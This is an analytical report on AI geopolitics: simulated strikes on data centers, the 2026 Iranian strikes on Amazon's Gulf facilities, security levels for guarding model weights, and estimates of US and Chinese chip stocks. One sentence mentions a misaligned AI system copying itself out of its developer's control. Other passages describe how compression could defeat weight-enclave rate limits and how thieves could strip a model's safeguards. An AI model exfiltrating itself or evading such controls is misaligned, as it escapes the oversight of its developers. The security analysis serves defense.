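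The delay can also hide a change in running capacity. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Suppose the United States therefore has 75 units of chips and China has 9, the share the modeler gives it at the time of the strike. An attack that destroys 90 percent of the American chips leaves the United States with 7.5 units. If both countries' models are equally good, China is now slightly ahead in running capacity. With normal deliveries to both sides, the United States would regain the lead in about nine days, or in five or six weeks if China had 14 units. In a total freeze, China would stay ahead until one side lost more chips or found better methods.

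Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress but keep adding chips. To make the deal enforceable, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's creators, explains that each country would also keep a smaller, agreed stock of chips in "cold storage." If the deal collapsed, each country would lose its exposed data centers and depend on the chips it had stored.

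Under the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 percent. The cold storage would be divided according to the balance before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. Forethought calculates that destroying the exposed data centers would severely hurt both countries, but would also reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. It concludes that China might decline to carry out the destruction even if the United States broke the deal.

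The simulation's results also leave out the value of trained models. They measure only the date of the next milestone, so a country gets no credit for being able to keep using an excellent model it already has. Forethought worries that under Plan A, a country that broke the deal could copy out its weights and algorithmic insights just before its data centers were destroyed, then start the race to rebuild with a decisive advantage. After an ordinary strike, the defender would also keep any model it had stored elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they had made it.

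If a country's existing models can do most of what it needs in a war, losing 90 percent of its capacity to run them could do more harm than a three-year delay to superintelligence. A simulation of relative standing would have to track both countries' models and chips together, including any weights that one had stolen from the other.

### Paying for the replacements

The modeler also assumes that the defender keeps to its original construction schedule, whatever it costs. American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Investors and insurers might not want to finance more once missiles began hitting existing ones. The modeler recognizes this and suggests that the government might pay instead, reasoning that clusters important enough for an enemy to bomb would also be worth rebuilding.

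A fall in spending could do more harm than the attack itself. In the earlier example, a country that lost 90 percent of its chips was about two months behind schedule after two years. If its deliveries fell by half instead, it would be about seven months behind, and if both happened, about ten. A government recovering from a strike should therefore worry at least as much about keeping construction going as about lost hardware.

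*AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a rival could slow construction without firing anything, by inflaming local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects that supply them. This would take far longer than a missile strike, but a lasting reduction in new capacity is worth more to the attacker than a single loss of existing capacity. It is unclear how much more, because the paper's model is qualitative and has no numerical simulation, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes.

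In a freeze, money matters much less, although investors or a government could still pay for repairs, power, and chips from owners abroad.

### Reaching the targets

The simulated delays depend on the share of a country's compute that an attacker destroys, however many targets that takes. The modeler conservatively estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, counting both data centers and the supply chain. A single site might require separate hits on several data halls or grid connections. For comparison, Ukrainian drones took out three of the Russian internet company Yandex's data centers in October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

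This would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to destroy many more targets, most of them an ocean away, and its armed forces are less able to operate at that distance. The modeler considers a preemptive Chinese strike on this scale almost infeasible. Repeated destruction would be harder still, since China would have to keep finding and hitting new American data centers for years while the United States fought back.

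The 90 percent figure is therefore an assumption about a very successful attack. It also depends on counting each data center as either working or destroyed. A real strike might cut the power or flood a hall but leave many of the chips usable, and with chip supply frozen, the owner would have a strong reason to salvage them.

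## What the 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers destroyed

Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show how much a strike destroys and how much it leaves. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, rents computers and storage to businesses and governments. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that AWS has 39 regions around the world, each with at least three "availability zones." A zone is one or more data centers, far enough from the region's other zones that a fire or power cut should not spread, but within 100 kilometers of them. If one zone fails, the others should be able to take over its work. The guards, fences and alarms at these sites are meant to stop intruders and offer no protection against missiles.

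### The attacks

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back across the region. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the Emirati military counted two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones aimed at the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

AWS (2026) reported in a public event log that an object hit a data center in zone 2, one of its three UAE zones, at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its backup generators. Zones 1 and 3 kept working, and AWS advised customers to move there. About 17 hours later, zone 3 also lost power, and within minutes so did a zone in Bahrain. AWS then told customers to move to other regions, ideally in Europe. It later confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities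 directly and that another had struck near its Bahrain facility.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes these losses as simultaneous, but the 17 hours between them gave customers time to move their data. Those who copied it out of the Gulf were safe, while those who moved only as far as zone 3 went down a second time.

Drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. A truce followed, but fighting resumed in July. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).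 Morales (2026) notes in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* that Amazon had already stopped using the site in early April.

### Damage and repairs

Much of the damage came after the impacts. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware also reported mechanical failures in the cooling systems.

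Losing two of the three UAE zones also disrupted the surviving one, zone 1. AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to keep running if any one zone fails completely. With two zones down, customers across the region often could not read or write their files. They also could not start new machines in zone 1, although machines already running there mostly kept running. By March 3, AWS had used software changes alone to let customers store new files and read them back, but many files stored before the strikes were out of reach until AWS could repair the hardware.

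The simulated strikes on whole countries remove computing power in proportion to the sites destroyed. In the UAE, the immediate loss was larger than proportional because machines in the undamaged zone depended on services in the other two. The permanent loss may be smaller. Drones hit zones 2 and 3 directly, but in September AWS was still trying to recover customers' data in zone 3 and had given up on recovering it only in zone 2.

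AWS's forecasts of the repair time grew longer with each assessment:

| Date of forecast | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Several hours | Not yet damaged |
| March 2 | At least a day | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months | Several months |
| September 15 | No date; an update "in the coming months" | No date; an update in early 2027 |

In its September update, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS admitted that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in zone 2 of the UAE. Most customers in both regions had already moved by then, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). In mid-November, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page that tracks the company's status reports, marked them as major outages while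 the regions on other continents were running normally.

Amazon could afford the repairs. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. But repairs were risky while the war might restart, and chip shortages could make parts harder to get, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon could also put new hardware somewhere safer. A few weeks before the September update, it announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana.

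The eight months are therefore a poor guide to how fast a country could rebuild its installed compute. Replacement servers in Louisiana wouldn't help a bank that needs its data in Bahrain, but they would add as much to total American compute as servers anywhere else.

### Who recovered

Some AWS customers were back online within a day. Kong, a software company that manages traffic between other firms' programs, first tried to move its UAE service to Bahrain, but AWS was failing there too. According to *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), Kong had a read-only version running by the evening of March 2, about 12 hours after the second UAE zone went down. Kong's customers could fetch their existing settings but not yet change them.

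Several consumer services also returned quickly, while the damaged sites were still down. The business news site EnterpriseAM reported that Careem (ride-hailing), Talabat (food delivery), the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan were working again, and that affected services were recovering by moving to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM lost its own website in the outage, moved it to another AWS region and filled in the missing data by hand from computers in its offices.

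AWS leaves backups in other regions to its customers, so how well a customer did depended largely on what it had set up beforehand. The data company Snowflake, in its incident notice *AWS* (2026), advised customers who used replication, which keeps an up-to-date copy elsewhere, to switch to that copy. The others had to wait for the power to return, which AWS then expected to take a day or more.

The database company MongoDB ran customers' databases on AWS machines in Bahrain. After the region went offline, MongoDB could not move, back up or restore those databases. It marked its status-page notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), "resolved" on September 3, but only to tidy up the page; the outage continued. On September 15, AWS announced that anything held only in Bahrain was gone.

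The law prevented other customers from moving their data to a working region abroad. Many government agencies, banks and health providers in the Gulf have to keep their data inside national borders. Christian expects that governments may eventually have to relax these rules. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down when Careem and the others had returned, though it is unclear whether these rules caused the delay.

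### What this means for weights

A finished model is easier to save than a bank's records, which change every minute, because a week-old copy of its weights is still complete. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. An owner who began copying when the first UAE zone failed could have finished long before the next one did, as long as the file was not in the burning building.

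A model still in training is more like the bank's records, because a strike on the cluster erases any training done since the last copy was saved elsewhere.

The distance between copies matters more than their number. S3 protected customers' files against the loss of any one zone, but the zones were close enough for one attack to reach several. Even a second country was not far enough away for Kong. A copy in Europe or America would have survived all of Iran's attacks in the Gulf.

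Widely used models probably have distant copies already, because every site that runs a model needs its weights. Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use trained models from various developers, was still disrupted in the UAE in mid-November, but the same models could still run elsewhere. In terms of AI standing, the strikes removed capacity to run models in one place but did not affect the best model.

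An unreleased model is more vulnerable to strikes because its developer may keep the weights in only one or two places, partly because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A government that ordered a developer to keep its weights at a single secure site would create the same risk that data residency rules created for banks in the Gulf.

Customers who saved their data still needed machines to process it. On March 1, when only one UAE zone was down, customers moving to the other two already faced longer waits, and AWS suggested trying a different type of machine if their first choice was unavailable. AWS regions elsewhere had much more room. As a rough guide, if all 39 regions were the same size, which they are not, losing two would give the other 37 only about 5 percent more work. By comparison, if an attack destroyed 90 percent of a country's AI chips, each surviving chip would have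 to do ten times as much work.

Spare AI capacity is also harder to find than ordinary cloud capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce it already is.

### Differences from an attack on frontier AI

The damaged sites were general-purpose cloud facilities, which stored files and ran apps and websites. A frontier AI campus has far more computing power. Project Rainier, which Amazon built in Indiana for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security.

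Such a campus might be easier to disable than an ordinary data center. AI racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and Brookings notes that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The Gulf strikes don't show how many of the campus's chips would survive, because AWS has not said how many servers it lost or saved. Amazon also had less reason to salvage old equipment than it would have in a chip supply freeze.

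The strikes also did not test whether destroying data centers changes who leads in AI. Iran was not competing for that lead, and damaging Amazon's facilities did not improve Iran's own models. The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. The analysts in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) treated the strikes as a sign of AI's growing strategic role. Their claim concerns why data centers make attractive targets and does not depend on what the attacker gained.

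The UAE's AI plans were more at risk than any other country's. About a month after the first strikes, Iran threatened a $30 billion data center there belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure venture, but did not carry out the threat. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE, and that the Emirati government was considering putting data centers underground. OpenAI's expected share of the complex was 20 percent, or one gigawatt, more than Project Rainier draws. The war may well have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI's role in the complex dates from May 2025, so it had already gone about nine months without a lease when the strikes began.

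## Security studies of whether weights and know-how can be stolen

The Gulf strikes took away places to run AI models but left the models intact, because a widely used model has copies on other continents. Weight theft, copying a model's weight file without its owner's consent, also leaves the owner with a working model but gives a rival the same model. How much that would change the two sides' standing depends on whether a state can obtain the weights and how much it can do with the file.

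### Five levels of security

Most work on the subject uses a scale that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then worked out which defenses would probably stop each class. A developer at level 3 on the scale, for example, should be safe from most attackers in the third class but not from those in the fourth.

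A follow-up on the secrecy of research methods, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, keeps the same five classes:

| Level | Attackers the defenses should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
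| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

The same state can therefore be a level 4 attacker one day and a level 5 attacker another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. If two countries were racing toward superintelligence, each would presumably give that kind of priority to stealing the other's best model.

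### Where the laboratories stand

Companies reveal little about their own security, so the published estimates are mostly outsiders' judgments. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier laboratories at the end of level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some far behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* guesses that OpenAI was slightly above level 2 and treats Google DeepMind's claim to have reached level 2 as credible. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to level 3.

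The companies may have gained about a level in a year, or the estimators may have different standards. Either way, level 3 is not meant to stop a state. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, another group of analysts reached the same conclusion about the data centers and the laboratories. This fits Wildeford and Delaney's judgment that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

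FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind, so ordinary security certificates do not help much. The US standards agency NIST has started to fill this gap with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the computers, storage and networks that handle AI work. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the systems that manage power and cooling to a companion project.

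### Plans for level 5

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from the laboratories, government specialists and data center operators. It aims to give laboratories the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard is dated March 2026 and came out as a paper in May. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

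The central idea is a "weight enclave," a sealed section of a network that already has no connection to the outside world. Only approved, digitally signed code can run inside it. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave per second, so smuggling out the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. The secure areas follow American rules for intelligence facilities, with radio shielding and normally no windows. At least two people with security clearances must be present at all times.

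Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service without government help. They also acknowledge that today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protections the design needs. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, depends on the host computer's processor to keep the chip's memory private, whereas the standard calls for the AI chip to do this itself. Chipmakers have to build such features in before production, which takes years.

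A frozen chip supply would make that last problem much worse. If deliveries stopped before chips with the new protections arrived, developers would have to guard their weights on the chips they already had, and those weights might be worth more than ever.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a more limited facility that its designers think developers can build now with proven technology. It would only run finished models, and its software would stay fixed. One-way data links and strict partitions would protect the weights. These restrictions make it impractical for most customers, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It is presumably easier to secure than a research laboratory because nobody is constantly changing the code. But it would not protect a model during training, and a rival that wants the newest model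 may try to steal it before it reaches the facility.

### What the record holds

No developer or government appears to have confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. The known incidents are of other kinds.

RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by early 2024, or arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, people with legitimate access leaked the file, without a break-in at a data center. Both companies were fairly open with their models, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a secretive developer can protect its own.

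*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. That is a serious lapse, but using a model is different from holding its weights, because the developer can cut off a user.

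The American government's public warnings in 2026 have concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. CNAS (2026) quotes an April warning, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September warning about six Chinese firms. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts had seen many attempts to copy models through their outputs but, as of February, no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the skilled and patient hackers who often work for states.

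The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A state could run a stolen model in secret and would have good reason to. If it published the model or sold access to it, Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the developer could easily recognize it, for instance by typing in a secret phrase that the model had learned to respond to. Most AI companies also don't have to report break-ins. According to IAPS, OpenAI judged that the hacker behind the 2023 breach was acting alone, so it did not notify the authorities.

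### File size as a defense

Weights are larger than most secrets, which both RAND and IAPS count in the defender's favor. Nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and a large file leaving a data center is easier to spot than a small one.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink a weight file more than 16-fold for transfer with little loss of quality. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM, is a co-author. In the paper's theft scenario, loosely based on OpenAI's GPT-4, this compression cut the time needed from months to days. The researchers demonstrated the 16-fold figure on an open model with only 1.5 billion weights. Larger models seemed to compress even better in a partial test, but they did not try the method on a frontier model.

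A shorter theft is also less likely to be caught. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance of noticing the intruder every day. If that chance were 1 percent (an invented figure), a 160-day theft would go unnoticed 20 percent of the time, and a 10-day theft 90 percent of the time.

This also matters for weight enclaves, which rely on the weight file being much larger than the model's normal output. Suppose a developer limits outgoing data so that the full-size weights would take ten years to leak. At a sixteenth of the size, they would take seven and a half months. The developer could cut the limit to a sixteenth too, but that would also restrict how much useful work the model could send out.

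Brown and colleagues prefer hidden marks in the weights to the other defenses they examined. The marks are cheap and let an owner identify a stolen copy, which would help prove a theft afterwards, but they would not stop a government from using a copy it kept out of sight.

### What a thief gets

According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only two more things to use the model: enough chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

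The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The thief does not get the training data, the code, the records of failed experiments or the researchers who would build the next version. Theft can immediately make a country's best model as good as its rival's, but it adds no chips and only indirectly helps the country improve its models faster.

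Banerjee's list of motives, which its author calls hastily written, helps show who would want weights on those terms. Profit is a poor motive because a thief selling access to the model would compete with a developer that has more chips and lower costs, and that could respond by releasing something better. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the file, but Banerjee doubts it is worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

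Weights might also be taken for reasons that have little to do with overtaking a rival. A thief might want to use a model without safeguards for surveillance or to develop weapons, and a misaligned AI system might copy itself out of its developer's control. Activists might also publish the weights on principle, which would affect countries' AI standing because every country with suitable chips could then run the same best model.

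The most important motive for theft here is to get an unreleased model that can speed up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a developer has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast, and a lagging country that steals it gets the same boost. A country with few chips would probably get a smaller boost, because it could not run as many AI researchers or experiments as the developer. It could still gain a lot compared with having no such model.

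Weights and know-how may also be hard to separate cleanly. If a developer trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might learn the company's methods by asking the model about them. A reader who commented on Banerjee's list doubts that today's models contain such material. Banerjee makes a simpler and seemingly stronger point that an intruder with enough access to take the weights has probably already taken many of the developer's other secrets.

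### Know-how as a target

Algorithmic insights are the unpublished know-how behind a model, such as training methods, ways of preparing data and results of experiments. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that had learned of it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have applied it to each new model it built.

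Insights are also harder to protect than weights. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while a training method exists in code, documents, slides, chat messages and the heads of the many engineers who need to know it to use it. A method can also be short enough to reveal in conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind nearly all modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Competitors can infer some methods from how the finished product behaves.

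RAND's researchers identified 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts they consulted thought human routes, such as spies, careless conversations and departing staff, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Thiergart mentions one real case, in which a Chinese engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs.

The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. At level 2, sensitive work is shared only with the teams that need it. Level 4 adds strict rules on foreign travel, periodic compulsory holidays (a colleague may notice something odd while the usual person is away), and soundproof rooms without wireless internet. At level 5, staff do all their work on the methods at approved sites and may have to live there, and nobody may work in more than one top compartment.

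Such rules slow the research they protect, because progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed on the need for strong security and on its drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned the value of soundproofing and radio shielding, but most former intelligence officials considered them essential.

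Theft of insights would help a country with few chips, but there is a limit to how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. Take the earlier example of one side with 100 units of chips and the other with 15. If the smaller side's methods were seven months behind and it stole everything it lacked, its chips would go about 1.8 times as far in training, as if it had 27 units. To match 100 units it would need nearly two years' worth of methods that it did not already have. (This assumes that better methods help small and large users equally.)

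A freeze would make better methods more valuable to both sides. Such know-how is easy to steal because it is spread across laptops, documents and people, which also makes it very hard to destroy with a strike on a data center.

### Secrecy against backup

Weights lack that natural protection, especially those of an unreleased model kept at a single site. Keeping copies at distant sites would help the model survive a strike but give thieves more places to steal it from.

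Keeping copies at more sites raises the risk of theft but lowers the risk of losing every copy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at any one site and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying it, with each site independent of the others. With copies at n sites, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98^n, and the chance that an attack destroys them all is 0.5^n.

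| Copies | Chance a thief gets one | Chance an attack destroys all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |

The first few extra copies provide most of the protection against loss. Going from one copy to five lowers the risk of losing the model by 47 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 8. Going from five to ten lowers the risk of loss by only 3 points and raises the risk of theft by 9. A developer content with a handful of copies can therefore avoid much of the tension between the two risks. But these figures assume that the risks at each site are independent, which is optimistic. The Gulf attacks hit several neighboring sites in one campaign, and one corrupt employee with access to every site could compromise them all.

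The security documents mostly leave this choice to the developer. RAND's 2024 study covers theft and leaves keeping a model available out of scope, though it acknowledges that availability matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concentrate on secrecy. Their level 5 allows no exceptions to security rules, even when systems are down. Their level 4 includes copies that expire or delete themselves, and compulsory hardware replacement at short intervals. If the replacement rule applied to AI chips, an owner would struggle to follow it during a chip freeze. RAND's stated goals for inference data centers are to keep the weights secret and unaltered.

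The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to dealing with the problem. It names availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, but a developer may have several enclaves in different places. The enclaves cannot be directly networked, so staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. The rules therefore allow a developer to keep a distant backup, but do not require one. Later versions may require one, because the task force expects to adopt most controls from existing high-security standards, which usually include backups at a second site.

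AWS customers in the Gulf had time between outages to copy their data abroad over the network. A developer that keeps its weights in an enclave could not do this in a war, because the limit that slows a thief would slow an evacuation just as much. Someone would have to carry out a drive, and two people would have to authorize it. Making the copy before a war would be much safer.

Encryption could ease the trade-off considerably. A thief cannot use an encrypted backup without its key, so an owner could store copies in many places with little added risk. The owner would then have to protect the key, which is easy to steal because it is tiny. The owner can split it among several custodians so that, say, any three of five can restore it together. But if an attack killed too many of the custodians or destroyed their pieces of the key, the owner could not open the copies.

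A country could preserve its best model by storing encrypted copies on a few drives. Running the model would expose the weights much more, because chips have to work on decrypted weights, so the model could be stolen from any site that runs it. To keep the model running after losing most of its data centers, the country would need it on chips at many sites, with level 5 protection and vetted staff at each.

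Deterrence might reduce both theft and sabotage. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank priorities for the field. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. This proposal conflicts with MAIM. A government that persuaded its rivals never to attack its data centers would have less need for backups, but by Hendrycks's reasoning it would also have removed the main restraint on a race to superintelligence.

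## Measured chip stocks and what a trained model can do with them

A country can preserve its best model on a few encrypted drives, but how much work it gets from that model depends on its chips. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit calculations per second. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

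### Counting the chips

Estimates usually start from chip sales. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that 20 million H100-equivalents have been sold worldwide since 2022, of which cloud companies headquartered in the United States hold about 16 million. Some of those chips are abroad, so counts by owner and by location differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. Out of 20 million, that would be 14.4 million and about 2 million.

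ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, however they got it. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
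| Total | about 2,800 | 1,800–4,800 |

The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million. That is close to Epoch's 10 percent, although the two counts share some sales data. Chinese companies use the rented chips over the internet, and those chips are mostly in Southeast Asia.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Smuggled chips are much harder to count. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, whose estimates range from 17,500 to 780,000 chips. For 2025, it assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, drew from those ranges at random 200,000 times and took the median result. It then raised its estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 chips after news of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion.

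Customs records are another way to look for smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one of the two sets of figures. Many servers also contain no AI chips, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

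Nanos and his co-authors, who work at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips do as much computing per megawatt as Amazon's Project Rainier, that is around 940,000 H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's median for smuggling but still inside its range. (This takes the "high-end processors" in Rainier's published figure to be H100s.)

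ChinaTalk also checked its total by adding up the computing that China's AI companies would need for their known work, which again came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the demand figure involves even more guesswork. A reader pointed to another check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) If the official figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside the country. If it refers to 8-bit calculations, it equals only half as many H100-equivalents.

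These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's plans to 2031 expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 20 million that all the companies together had sold before. If national shares stay the same, the United States would have about 31 million by the end of the year and China about 4.3 million. These figures are rough because they leave out other designers' 2026 sales, such as the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. They may also overstate China's total, since its legal access to Nvidia's best chips has ended.

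They do let us replace the invented stocks of 100 and 15 in the earlier example with measured ones. If both countries had equally good models, China would have to destroy more than 86 percent of American chips to have more capacity to run them.

### Horinger from above

Sales data show how many chips exist but not whether they have been installed, so analysts look at data centers to find out. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI sites, a campus in Inner Mongolia.

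Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of the campus's roofs. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the machines inside can draw. The northernmost of the campus's three zones had few cooling towers, so they judged that it probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

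They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored "ghosts" showed that fan blades had moved while the satellite was taking the picture. Three buildings, totaling about 170 megawatts, appeared to be working. Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. Their estimate was 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

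That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the range.

It may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That would still be about a ninth of Colossus 2.

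The gap between the biggest sites looks likely to widen. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, the fourth building should open in late December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, bringing the total to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity when Horinger's fifth building opened.

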